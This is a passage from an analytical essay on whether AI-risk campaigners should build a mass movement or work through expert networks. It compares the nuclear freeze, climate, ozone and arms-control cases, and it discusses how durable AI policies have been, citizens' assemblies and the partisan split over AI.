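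A simple demand and existing organizations fit the three outcomes better. Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement* records that New Jersey's 1982 ballot question began by asking whether voters supported "a mutual United States–Soviet Union nuclear weapons 'freeze.'" Voters could easily understand that demand and vote on it. Pandemic preparedness means monitoring sewage, building vaccine factories, stocking masks and inspecting laboratories, none of which would stop a pandemic by itself.

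Organizations mattered because they already had members. The National Council of Churches, most major Protestant denominations and 25 national unions endorsed the nuclear freeze. Catholic bishops did not endorse it by name, but in 1983 they called for a halt in nearly the same words. A parish that took up the freeze had a hall, a mailing list and people who saw each other every week, which helps solve Olson's free-rider problem. The climate strikers likewise saw each other at school. Public health agencies have expert staff but no comparable membership.

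### How AI resembles each case

AI campaigners can ask for something nearly as simple as the freeze. Forsberg's proposal applied to both superpowers, so opponents couldn't easily say it would let the Soviet Union get ahead. Most Americans think their country has to compete with China on AI, and a pause that takes effect only if every leading country agrees would address that worry in the same way. Such a pause would be harder to verify than the freeze, because satellites can photograph missile silos but can't see what a company is doing with its computers.

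The unions and religious groups that endorsed the nuclear freeze backed that movement's central demand. Those that have joined AI campaigns have mostly committed themselves to less. The teachers' federation and the actors' union signed a much broader declaration, and there is no evidence that they would send members to march against extinction.

The conditions Meyer describes seem to be forming around AI, since researchers and company leaders were publicly calling for a slowdown in September 2026, but the marches have stayed small so far. If his account is right, a larger movement would also be easy to calm. Governments and companies could announce inspections or open negotiations, and many supporters would drop out before anyone knew whether the measures worked.

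In other ways AI is more like climate change. Hundreds of millions of people use AI, as they use cars and heating, whereas ordinary Americans did not use nuclear weapons. The AI risk and climate movements also both face companies with a great deal to lose. But they differ in how local harms relate to their goals. A flood is a small part of the danger that climate campaigners warn about, so a flooded homeowner has a reason to support them, while noise from a data center gives its neighbors no such reason to support a halt to superintelligence.

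The pandemic case suggests that an AI accident may not create a mass movement. After an AI disaster, the bereaved might want compensation and an inquiry, while everyone else might want normal life back. But an identifiable company could be responsible for an AI disaster, and most pandemics have no comparable culprit. That company would give organizers a target for public anger that they did not have with Covid-19.

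### How far three cases go

The nuclear freeze movement shows that people can turn out in large numbers over a catastrophe that has not happened. As a single case, it can't show how likely they are to do so, or how often such movements last.

Three cases also can't establish which conditions matter. Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and these cases cover three of them. The freeze differed from pandemic preparedness in its slogan, its church support and the fear caused by the president's own officials, so comparing the two can't separate the effects of these differences. The cases are not fully independent either, because the German Greens drew on the antinuclear movement before they became the party of climate policy.

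Writers discuss nuclear war and climate change because those risks produced famous movements, which biases the sample. Asteroid impacts and enormous volcanic eruptions could also kill vast numbers of people, but neither has ever drawn large protests. A fairer sample would start with catastrophes that experts had warned about, including those the public ignored, and count how many drew large numbers of members or marchers. The nuclear freeze movement would probably look like an exception in that sample.

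## Policy won by expert networks without a mass movement

Asteroids have never drawn a large protest, but in 2005 Congress ordered NASA to find 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids at least 140 meters wide. Astronomers had pressed for a wider search, and no industry had a strong reason to oppose it. AI safety may not need a mass constituency if small groups of experts can win policies like this on their own, though AI companies have far more to lose from strict rules than anyone did from a telescope survey.

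### How experts gain influence

The political scientist Peter Haas studied epistemic communities, which are networks of recognized experts who share beliefs about a problem and advise governments on it. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on the subject, listed four things their members share:

1. values that give them a reason to act
2. beliefs about what causes the problem, and therefore about what would help
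3. standards for judging evidence
4. a policy project to which they apply their expertise, because they think it will make people better off

By this definition, economists in general are a profession, because they share methods but not values. Keynesian economists could be an epistemic community. An interest group will keep lobbying even if the evidence turns against it, whereas Haas thought members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate if new facts undermined their beliefs about causes.

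Expert networks begin to gain influence when officials are uncertain. Officials usually follow habit until a crisis or a widely reported scientific finding shows them that they don't understand a problem. They may not even know which policy would help them politically. They turn to experts, who explain the causes, rule out some options and help draft a policy. Some of the experts then take jobs in ministries and international agencies, where they can shape decisions long after the crisis. Governments that have accepted the advice may also persuade other governments to accept it.

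Haas did not claim that experts usually get their way. Leaders may consult them to justify a decision they have already made, or to have someone to blame if it goes wrong. When experts disagree and split into camps, politics tends to decide the matter. He also noted earlier research which found that scientists had slight and short-lived influence on American policy. His theory may look stronger than it is because of the cases researchers chose. Cross's *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (2013) found that most of the research had focused narrowly on groups of scientists.

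### The ozone treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. Officials could not check this for themselves. According to Haas's *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), the upper atmosphere has at least 192 chemical reactions and 48 processes driven by light, and most computer models included 150 or fewer of them. The forecasts also depended heavily on assumptions. The projected harm to public health was 90 percent greater if CFC emissions grew by 2.5 percent a year instead of 1.2 percent.

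Some of the people who interpreted this science for governments were themselves officials. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a list based on Haas's work, includes Molina, Rowland, Robert Watson of NASA and Richard Benedick, the State Department official who led the American negotiators. Haas found that the group affected the timing and strictness of CFC rules. Most importantly, it influenced the US government and DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, whose decisions changed what other governments and companies could do. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed industrial countries to halving their use of the main CFCs, and 93 countries agreed to a ban in 1990.

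The public had helped earlier. IGSD's *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025) records that a call for a boycott accompanied the 1974 warning. Aerosol cans became a major political issue in the United States, according to *The evolution of policy responses to stratospheric ozone depletion*. NJIT's *Stratospheric Ozone Layer Depletion* reports that within about a year Johnson Wax, the country's fifth-largest producer of aerosol cans, promised to stop using CFCs and Oregon banned them in aerosols. A federal ban on most CFC aerosols followed in 1978. But consumers gave up very little by boycotting aerosols, because they could buy a roll-on deodorant instead. Many people would have to give up much more to boycott AI.

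DuPont resisted for years before it changed sides, and scholars disagree about why. Haas credits the experts. Maxwell (1997) argues that DuPont was pursuing its own economic interests under the threat of domestic regulation. That threat was real, and Benedick told a senator in 1987 that pending bills to restrict CFCs had helped him negotiate. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, emphasizes that ozone depletion had a mainly technological solution, which gave companies a central role. DuPont could sell the chemicals that replaced CFCs, but an AI company that gave up building superintelligence would have no obvious replacement to sell.

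### Nuclear arms control

The experts behind nuclear arms control persuaded their own government first. Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) traces how American scientists and strategists developed the idea that rivals could make nuclear war less likely by limiting certain weapons. They also concluded that missile defenses could be dangerous, because a country that thought it could block a retaliatory strike might be more willing to attack first, and its rival would build more missiles to get through.

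Several of these experts advised presidents. Jerome Wiesner, a member of Eisenhower's first science advisory committee, had directed the staff of a study of nuclear defense. The study convinced him that the country could not really protect its people in a global nuclear war. The American government adopted the experts' ideas as the basis for negotiations, and they spread to the Soviet Union. In 1972 the two countries signed a treaty limiting missile defenses.

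Adler found that this epistemic community consisted of several factions with enough in common to oppose their rivals. The community also had outside help. The peace group SANE sometimes supported the arms controllers, though it wanted a very different world from the one they had in mind. In 1968 and 1969, residents of suburbs around Chicago, Boston and Seattle protested against Army plans to put nuclear-armed interceptors near their homes, and physicists near Chicago helped organize them. President Nixon moved the sites away from cities. A Senate amendment to block the program failed after a 50–50 vote.

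People who didn't want missiles near their homes therefore helped experts who worried about strategic stability. This precedent is encouraging for AI campaigners who want support from opponents of data centers. But the residents and the experts opposed the same weapon, while most opponents of data centers are not campaigning against superintelligence.

### How Britain came to test AI models

Adler's history has appealed to people close to AI safety. *[Linkpost] The emergence of cooperation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends it because the arms controllers were "in many ways similar to the EA community." The founding of the UK's AI Safety Institute in 2023 is probably the EA community's best example of similar success.

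In March 2023 the British government published a white paper that proposed light regulation of AI and no new regulator. ChatGPT had been out for four months, and OpenAI released the more capable GPT-4 that month. In May, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The following week all three joined hundreds of researchers in signing the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. This fits the first step in Haas's account, because officials faced a danger that prominent experts took seriously and had few people who could assess it.

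The government had already promised £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI. The chair it chose in June was Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had just warned in the Financial Times against a race to "God-like AI." His advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had founded the Alignment Research Center. The taskforce's first progress report, from September 2023, says the department employed only one researcher on the most advanced AI when Hogarth arrived. It also names the Center for AI Safety and the Alignment Research Center's testing team as partners. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, had funded both organizations.

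In November, Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute at a summit at Bletchley Park, where leading AI companies agreed that governments should test their models before release. Going from the promise of money to a permanent institute had taken about seven months. According to Transformer, the institute hired technical experts from the leading companies, and other governments set up similar bodies.

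The public had little part in this. More than 100 organizations and individuals, including Britain's Trades Union Congress, complained in an open letter that the summit had shut out the workers and communities most affected by AI.

The experts' influence is clearer in what the institute did than in the decision to create it. Sunak had his own reasons to act. He wanted Britain to lead in AI after Brexit, and Google DeepMind was based in London. Without Hogarth's network, he might have created an institute that studied bias or economic growth instead of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

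### Whether AI experts agree enough

AI researchers as a whole are too divided on catastrophic risk to be an epistemic community. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023, and between 38 and 51 percent, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something equally bad. Of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton warn of catastrophe, while Yann LeCun dismisses the idea.

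They also lack shared standards for judging the evidence. Scientists could measure ozone, and in 1985 a British team reported large losses over Antarctica, but no one has a comparable way to measure the chance that a future AI system will escape human control. In a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts about their field's mistakes, the main complaints included "overly theoretical argumentation," according to Transformer.

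The smaller network of people who work on AI safety comes closer to Haas's definition. Its members disagree about whether to demand a halt, but Adler's case suggests that factions can succeed if they share a limited goal. Testing was such a goal, because people who wanted to stop AI development, skeptics who wanted more evidence, and companies that wanted to look responsible could all support it. They would not have agreed on banning superintelligence, so the British success is weak evidence that experts could win a ban the same way.

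### Why quiet politics favors companies

Low public attention helps experts when nobody powerful opposes them, but it can favor companies that have a stake in the result. In *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2010), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper mainly found that "business power goes down as political salience goes up." He examined the rules on corporate takeovers in Europe and Japan, which few voters follow. Managers usually got the rules they wanted through what he calls quiet politics. According to *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), they relied more on their lobbying capacity and legislators' deference to them than on campaign donations.

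Research on American agencies supports the same conclusion. A 2006 study by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee of almost 1,700 public comments on proposed federal rules found that agencies tended to change the rules in the direction businesses asked for, but not in the direction other groups asked for.

Giving the decision to experts may not correct this. Culpepper (2021) argues in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* that expert committees favor business because companies appoint many of the members, and some members are managers themselves. The overlap is especially close in AI, where companies employ many of the leading experts and control access to the models. Daniel Filan, one of the 17 experts surveyed, compared the situation to people deeply worried about climate change having founded the three biggest oil companies.

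Haas's and Culpepper's findings together create a problem for AI safety insiders. One study in Haas's journal issue found that experts could agree only on matters "removed from the political whirl," but Culpepper found that business is strongest on those same matters. This matters little while experts and companies want the same thing. Once companies oppose the experts, insiders have little to bargain with, because they can't deliver votes or, as a large company can, threaten to move investment abroad.

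Culpepper thinks groups with less money can win by drawing media coverage to an issue. According to Prospect's review of *Billionaire Backlash*, his 2026 book with Taeku Lee, even the 2008 financial crisis was not enough by itself to produce strong financial rules. Scandals helped by making it embarrassing for legislators to side with lobbyists. But attention doesn't guarantee victory. When Swiss citizens voted on an inheritance tax, business groups united against it, persuaded many people that it would destroy small firms, and won.

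Companies have less political influence when they disagree, and Anthropic has funded one political network while OpenAI's president has funded an opposing one. Experts can therefore find an ally in the industry, but the policy they can win will depend on what that ally will accept.

### The insider route since 2025

The case for elite-only work is strongest if superintelligence could arrive within a few years. Hogarth's network helped create a government institute in seven months, while PauseAI UK is still years away from the number of volunteers it wants. Experts can also be more precise than a slogan, and a testing law needs that precision to define which models it covers, which abilities are dangerous and what happens when a model fails. Finally, experts can accept voluntary tests now and ask for compulsory ones later, whereas a group that recruited its members by promising a ban may lose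 them if it settles for less.

But much of the early progress depended on the companies' consent. The British institute's founding document says it is not a regulator, so it could not force companies to share their models. In April 2024 Politico reported that several companies had still not given the institute access to models before release, although the institute tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI later that year.

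Even in 2023, the companies cooperated only partly. The heads of Google and OpenAI asked for more regulation. Yet Google, Microsoft and others pressed the European Union to regulate the businesses that use large AI models instead of those that build them, according to *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023). *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, 2023) found that businesses favored laxer rules than other non-government groups did. The EU still passed its AI Act in 2024 with testing requirements that safety advocates wanted, so insiders have sometimes beaten company lobbying.

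Opposition can reduce what expert networks win, as it did in California. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Scott Wiener's first AI safety bill, which OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed. A year later he signed a weaker one that relied mainly on disclosure.

Opposition has become much better organized since then. Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC network, was formed in 2025, the year President Trump rescinded his predecessor's AI order. The experts' reputation has also suffered, partly because of their ties to the effective altruism movement. Transformer reported that a former Biden official told Politico that people on the left in Washington "think EAs are the devil." Officials who distrust the experts' motives are less likely to ask for their advice.

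Some prominent insiders have changed strategy. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who did as much as anyone to develop the argument that AI could cause extinction, long treated persuading the public as a distraction. They have since written a popular book and met with Senator Bernie Sanders, and Soares spoke at the March 2026 protest in San Francisco.

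Insiders never needed the public to ignore their issue completely. Americans' concern about AI rose sharply in the months before the Bletchley summit, and boycotts and protests helped the experts on ozone and missile defense. In 2023, AI insiders had public concern and faced no organized industry campaign against them. They can't expect those conditions now, even though some company leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026. Those leaders' agreement could again let insiders win measures the companies accept, but it would help much less with a ban on the systems the companies are trying to build.

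## Whether policy made without public mobilization is legitimate and lasts

President Biden's executive order on AI, which experts and officials had shaped, lasted less than fifteen months. No large group of voters defended it when President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. But research on other laws suggests that a policy can last without a mass constituency if a much smaller group defends it because they would lose something if it ended.

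### Why some reforms last

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik argued that the political struggle over a reform continues after it becomes law. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Can Democrats design social programs that survive?*, he said reforms tend to last when they create groups with a stake in them and lead companies or consumers to make investments that are hard to reverse. It also helps if a reform weakens the institutions its opponents rely on.

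Airline deregulation did all of this. In 1978 Congress set a date for abolishing the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had protected airlines from competition. *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008) adds that deregulation bankrupted the airlines that had gained most from the old rules, while new airlines appeared and companies invested in new routes. Anyone who wanted the old system back would have had to rebuild the agency and fight the new airlines.

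The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks but did not last nearly as well. Patashnik and Zelizer, in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013), point out that Congress kept its old procedures for passing tax bills, so lobbyists could win the breaks back one at a time. The reform benefited taxpayers in general, but none of them gained much by defending it.

AI safety rules look more like the tax reform. Patashnik, like James Q. Wilson, expects trouble for policies with scattered beneficiaries and a few big losers. Rules passed after a frightening event can also come to seem unnecessary. Patashnik and Zelizer ask whether people will still think the banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis are necessary after ten years of rising markets. A law passed because of the break-in at Hugging Face could seem that way too after a few years without a similar incident.

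Insiders could design rules that give some groups a reason to defend them. Patashnik and Zelizer note that when reforms with scattered beneficiaries last, they often do so because they bring money to companies that provide a service. A law requiring outside audits of advanced AI models would bring business to auditing firms, which would probably oppose its repeal whether or not the audits made anyone safer. Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, complain that policy analysts rarely consider whether a proposal will build such support.

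None of this requires a mass movement. Patashnik thinks that polls taken when a law passes are a poor guide to its future, and that organized interest groups matter most in the long run. But even a law with many beneficiaries can fail if they misunderstand it. In 1988 Congress voted by a wide margin to expand Medicare. Opponents falsely claimed that every older person would have to pay the maximum extra premium of $800, and Congress repealed the law about a year later.

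### The climate bill that failed

Theda Skocpol, another political scientist, thinks organized public support matters much more. In *Naming the Problem* (2013), she studied the cap-and-trade bill, which would have limited US carbon emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. Environmental groups and large companies negotiated the outline among themselves. The House passed a version 219 to 212 in June 2009, but a year later the Senate's Democratic leader gave up because he could not get the 60 votes he needed.

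Skocpol argues that the negotiations favored the companies. An electricity company could help write the bill while its trade association lobbied against it. The environmental groups' whole strategy depended on a deal, so they kept making concessions. AI companies can hedge in the same way. OpenAI signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House in September 2026, although its president was one of the largest donors to Leading the Future.

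Skocpol contrasts the climate bill with the health care reform the same Congress passed. A coalition called Health Care for America Now spent $47 million over two years, organized unions and community groups across the country, and kept pressing Democrats in their own districts until the final votes. Climate campaigners had more money, with one group alone spending $80 million to $100 million a year, but that group and others spent much of their money on advertising to the general public. Skocpol concludes that "only organizationally mobilized public opinion matters" to Congress.

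Her critics offered other explanations. Eric Pooley, who worked for the Environmental Defense Fund, which had helped lead the negotiations, wrote in Grist's *Why the climate bill failed* that campaigners had always wanted outside pressure as well as insider deals, but had no time to build a grassroots movement before the opportunity passed. He blamed execution rather than strategy. Joe Romm, a climate blogger, also replied in Grist, assigning only 5 percent of the blame to the bill's own side, and most of that to President Obama. Michael Grunwald wrote in Time that several Democrats from fossil-fuel-producing states opposed the bill and that Republicans opposed anything associated with Obama.

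These objections weaken Skocpol's comparison, because the two bills differed in much more than their campaigns. Health reform promised insurance to more than 30 million people, whereas cap and trade would have raised energy bills. The Washington insiders she interviewed also dismissed the health coalition's efforts, though they may have had trouble seeing what happened in distant districts. She has better evidence that the climate bill was never close to passing. She reports in *Learning from the cap-and-trade debate* that in April 2009 more than two dozen Democrats voted against letting climate legislation pass with a simple majority.

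The health law's later history supports Patashnik. Its expansion of Medicaid covered millions of people, and he says the expansion helped save the whole law from repeal. But Congress repealed several of the law's cost controls, including a tax on expensive insurance plans. Those controls would have helped nearly everyone a little over time, much as AI safety rules would.

Skocpol suggested that the next climate bill give most of the revenue from permits back to citizens. One such proposal would have paid a family of four about $1,100 a year, giving voters a visible reason to defend it. Alex Bores's plan to tax AI and pay for direct payments to citizens has a similar appeal. But his payments would grow as people used more AI, so the recipients might become a mass constituency against limits on it.

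In Grist's *Beyond baby steps*, climate activist Bill McKibben argued that a partial health reform still helps people, but a weak climate law may do little good because global warming has a deadline. People who expect superintelligence soon can likewise argue that a modest AI law may do little good, even if it survives for decades.

### What has happened to AI policies

The table lists seven attempts to make AI safer, with the public's role in each. The more recent entries draw on Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) and the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

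| Policy | Instrument | Public involvement | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's AI order, October 2023 | Executive order | Little | Trump rescinded it in January 2025 |
| Anthropic's promise to pause without adequate safeguards, 2023 | Company policy | None | Anthropic dropped it in February 2026 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Legislation | A public consultation and lobbying by civil society groups | In force, but the EU postponed its high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028 |
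| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Bill | Favorable polls and a letter from Hollywood figures | Governor Newsom vetoed it |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | State law | Advocacy groups, but no large campaign | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | State law | Advocacy groups, but no large campaign | The state amended it, and it takes effect in January 2027 |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Voluntary agreement | None | Too recent to judge |

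The EU's delay has a limited effect on catastrophic risk because the delayed high-risk duties mostly cover uses of AI in areas such as hiring, credit and policing. Separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.

Differences in legal form fit this pattern well. A president could revoke the order alone, and Anthropic could drop its own promise, and both did. A law is harder to undo because a legislature has to vote to repeal it, and none of the three laws in the table has been repealed. The White House Accord has no legal force, so a company could abandon it as easily as Anthropic dropped its promise.

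But the evidence is thin. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the RAISE Act has not taken effect. Patashnik cites research finding that federal programs have a 4 or 5 percent chance of ending or changing substantially in each year of their first decade. At that rate, more than nine in ten would get through their first year without substantial change, so the two state laws' survival so far is little evidence that they will last. Both laws also rely mainly on disclosure, which gives companies less reason to attack them.

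Two government bodies show that a policy's durability doesn't depend only on its legal form. Britain's AI Safety Institute was not created by an act of Parliament, but it survived a change of governing party in 2024 and was renamed in 2025. The American AI safety institute also outlasted Biden's order, with a new name and a narrower mission. Both had staff and working relationships with AI companies, the kind of investment Patashnik thinks makes a policy harder to reverse.

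Public support does little to explain which policies survived, because most Americans wanted AI regulated throughout this period. But none of the seven policies had a mass constituency behind it, so the table can't show whether one would have saved Biden's order or persuaded Newsom to sign SB 1047.

### The 99 to 1 vote

The two state laws might have been unenforceable if Congress had acted differently in 2025. That year the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas led the effort in the Senate, where a revised version made some federal broadband money conditional on states' compliance. Andrews's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* describes a deal between Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee that would have cut the ban to five years and exempted laws on children's online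 safety and people's images and likenesses.

Blackburn then abandoned the deal and offered an amendment to remove the ban. On July 1 the Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1, as Reuters' *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025) reported. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act had been signed yet, so the vote protected the states' power to make such laws as well as the laws they already had.

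Anton Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, considers this a victory for public opinion. He writes that opposition to the ban persuaded senators because it seemed genuine and because the ban's supporters had no good answer to it. Blackburn and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon voiced that opposition, and Leicht thinks PauseAI contributed far less than Bannon did. If he is right, public opinion can protect a policy even if few people belong to an organization that campaigns for it.

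Extensive organized opposition reinforced public opinion, though. According to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium, for now*, the opponents included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. These officials had their own laws and powers to defend, as Patashnik's theory predicts. The margin also exaggerates the opposition. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted no, so Cruz voted to remove his own proposal. Once the deal had collapsed, senators had little to gain by voting for the losing side.

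Catastrophe was not the main concern either. Blackburn wanted to protect laws on child safety and privacy. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, who cosponsored the amendment, spoke of robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving vehicles, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. People who cared about those subjects also protected laws on catastrophic risk, which might not have won that protection alone.

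The protection may not last either. A House committee chairman promised to keep trying for a ban on state rules, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Defenders of state regulation have to defeat every attempt in Congress to ban it.

### Consent and results

A policy can last for decades without citizens ever having agreed to it. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two reasons why people might accept a government's decisions. Input legitimacy comes from consent given beforehand, for example when citizens elect the people who decide. Output legitimacy comes from good results afterward. In *Governing in Europe* (1999), Scharpf applied this distinction to the European Union, whose voters have only weak control over what it does but may value what it achieves.

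Policies to prevent an AI catastrophe can't easily earn output legitimacy, because people can't see the catastrophes that were prevented. This may not matter much for a testing program that places almost no burden on the public. But a long halt to AI development would impose burdens that people could feel, and they would have to take the experts' word for the benefits. Getting the public's consent in advance is therefore more important for policies that impose greater burdens.

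Critics of AI safety insiders object that unelected donors are paying to shape the rules. In December 2023, Politico reported that the research organization RAND had helped draft parts of Biden's executive order on AI after receiving more than $15 million that year from Coefficient Giving. The funding can also make insiders less persuasive. Leicht says that senior Trump administration officials watch where AI safety money goes and readily dismiss advice they can link to the field's major funders.

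The insiders can reasonably argue that Biden was elected and could have rejected RAND's advice. AI companies also lobby, and a government that listened only to them would be no more democratic.

Democracies also delegate important decisions to experts. The British government sets an inflation target, and since 1997 the Bank of England has set interest rates to meet it. One reason is that politicians might cut rates to please voters before an election, causing higher inflation later. They might similarly be tempted to approve a risky AI model because it promised economic growth, so there is a case for letting an independent agency decide.

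Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, sets conditions for delegating power to unelected agencies in *Unelected Power* (2018). Legislators should be able to state the goal clearly and check whether the agency is meeting it, and should not hand over major choices about who gains and who loses. An agency that tests whether AI models can help someone make a biological weapon could come close to meeting these conditions. Giving an agency the power to halt superintelligence would not, because it would decide the future of whole industries and nobody could measure the danger it had prevented.

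The comparison with central banks also doesn't answer the objection about donors. Elected officials appoint central bankers and can question them in public, but don't choose the experts whom donors fund. Those experts could make their influence easier to accept by disclosing their funders and publishing the advice they give to governments.

### Citizens' assemblies on AI

Citizens' assemblies can involve the public without a movement. Organizers choose ordinary people by lottery, let them question experts and ask them to agree on recommendations.

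Citizens' assemblies on AI have mostly had little visible effect on policy. In November 2023 the People's Panel on AI brought 11 members of the British public to events held around the Bletchley summit. They made recommendations but had no seat at the summit. Belgium assembled 60 randomly chosen residents for three weekends in early 2024 to discuss AI in the European Union. They last met in April, a month after the European Parliament voted for the AI Act.

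Smaller exercises on narrow subjects have done better. In 2019 Britain's data protection regulator used citizens' juries to help write guidance on how organizations should explain decisions made with AI. In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans what principles an AI model should follow. It later added one of their principles, on respect for disability rights, to those it used to train Claude. In both cases, the organization that asked for advice could act on it directly.

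The assemblies that Pull the Plug wants would probably affect national law only if politicians promised to act on the results. In Ireland, for example, parliament had agreed to consider the recommendations of the assembly on abortion, which met in 2016 and 2017, and a referendum followed in 2018. About two-thirds of voters supported ending the constitutional ban, so the policy had the consent of far more people than the 99 citizens in the assembly.

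## Whether mass politics would split AI risk along party lines

Some people who worry about AI fear that a mass campaign would make catastrophic risk one party's cause, as happened with climate change. Democrats and Republicans have already begun to diverge on AI, though more over data centers and AI companies than over catastrophic risk. Before Ireland's 2018 referendum, by contrast, the leaders of the two largest parties both supported ending the abortion ban, so their voters did not have to choose between the policy and their party. American leaders seldom agree on issues that get this much attention.

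### How an issue becomes partisan

A party leader's position gives followers an elite cue, a signal about what position to take. The political scientist John Zaller explained in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) how such cues spread. Suppose the president says that pausing AI would hand victory to China, and the leader of the other party says that without a pause, AI could kill everyone. People who follow politics closely hear both claims in the media and know which party each comes from, so they tend to accept their own side's claim and dismiss the other. People who barely follow politics hear hardly any of this and change their minds less.

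After a while, an opinion about AI becomes a sign of party identity. A Republican who wants to pause AI development may then sound like a Democrat to her friends, which gives her a reason to keep quiet or change her mind.

Leaders can also unite people. Zaller found that when both parties' leaders agree, the most attentive citizens on both sides move toward the shared position. For example, attentive liberals mostly supported the Vietnam War early on, then turned against it after prominent liberals did.

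Gabriel Lenz's *Follow the Leader?* (2012) used repeated surveys of the same people to test whether voters choose politicians for their policies or adopt the policies of politicians they already support. In the 2000 presidential campaign, George W. Bush wanted to let workers invest some of their Social Security taxes, and Al Gore opposed it. As the campaign went on, people's views on the plan came to match their votes more closely, mostly because people learned their candidate's position and adopted it, not because the issue changed their votes. If Lenz is right, a closer match between views on AI and votes could be a sign of polarization rather than of an issue public.

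*Who Gets to Come In?* (2025), a paper on attitudes to immigration, summarizes earlier research which found that cues have more influence when an issue is complex and when people know little about it or are not very involved. The danger from superintelligence is a good example of such an issue. A data center is a much weaker example, because its neighbors can hear the noise and read their own electricity bills.

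### What happened to climate change

In 1997, about half of Democrats and half of Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats and four in ten Republicans said so.

The partisan split over global warming was visible early. In the fall of 1997, the Clinton administration ran a publicity campaign about the issue, and Jon Krosnick and two colleagues surveyed Americans before and after it. Overall opinion barely changed, but strong Democrats moved toward the administration's position and strong Republicans moved away from it.

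Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, studied a longer period. They combined nearly 200 polls into a measure of climate skepticism, by year from 1986 to 2014 and by quarter from 2001. They used software to analyze news coverage for possible influences on skepticism, including statements by party leaders. These statements, especially those by Democrats, were associated with changes in skepticism, including among Republicans. Merkley and Stecula conclude that Republicans became more skeptical partly as a backlash against Democrats who warned about the climate.

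The polls and news coverage can't prove this, since politicians may be responding to a change in opinion that is already under way. Merkley and Stecula therefore added an experiment. They recruited 3,000 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and showed party cues to some of them. The site's workers do not represent the whole country.

A more familiar explanation is that fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks spread doubt. An essay from the Breakthrough Institute replies that even mainstream conservative outlets had a mixed record, and that Republicans heard most climate warnings from politicians they opposed. Both explanations may be partly right, and both could apply to AI, since the industry has a well-funded campaign and a growing number of Democrats criticize AI.

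Tesler (2017) found in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* that conservatives who followed the news more were more skeptical of climate change, but that following the news had no influence on their doubts about evolution. Politicians will probably find it harder to change people's concern about AI if it comes from religion or personal experience than if it comes from the news.

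### How the parties have changed places on AI

The best evidence of a trend comes from Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026), because Pew has asked the same question every year since 2021. The table shows the percentage of each party, including independents who lean toward it, who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life.

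| Year | Republicans | Democrats | Democrats minus Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45 | 31 | −14 |
| 2022 | 45 | 31 | −14 |
| 2023 | 59 | 46 | −13 |
| 2024 | 55 | 46 | −9 |
| 2025 | 50 | 51 | +1 |
| 2026 | 49 | 56 | +7 |

GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* cited the near tie between the parties in 2025 as evidence that dislike of AI crosses party lines. With another year of data, that near tie looks more like the point when Democrats overtook Republicans in concern about AI. Still, the 2026 gap was only half the size of the gap in 2021, when Republicans were more concerned.

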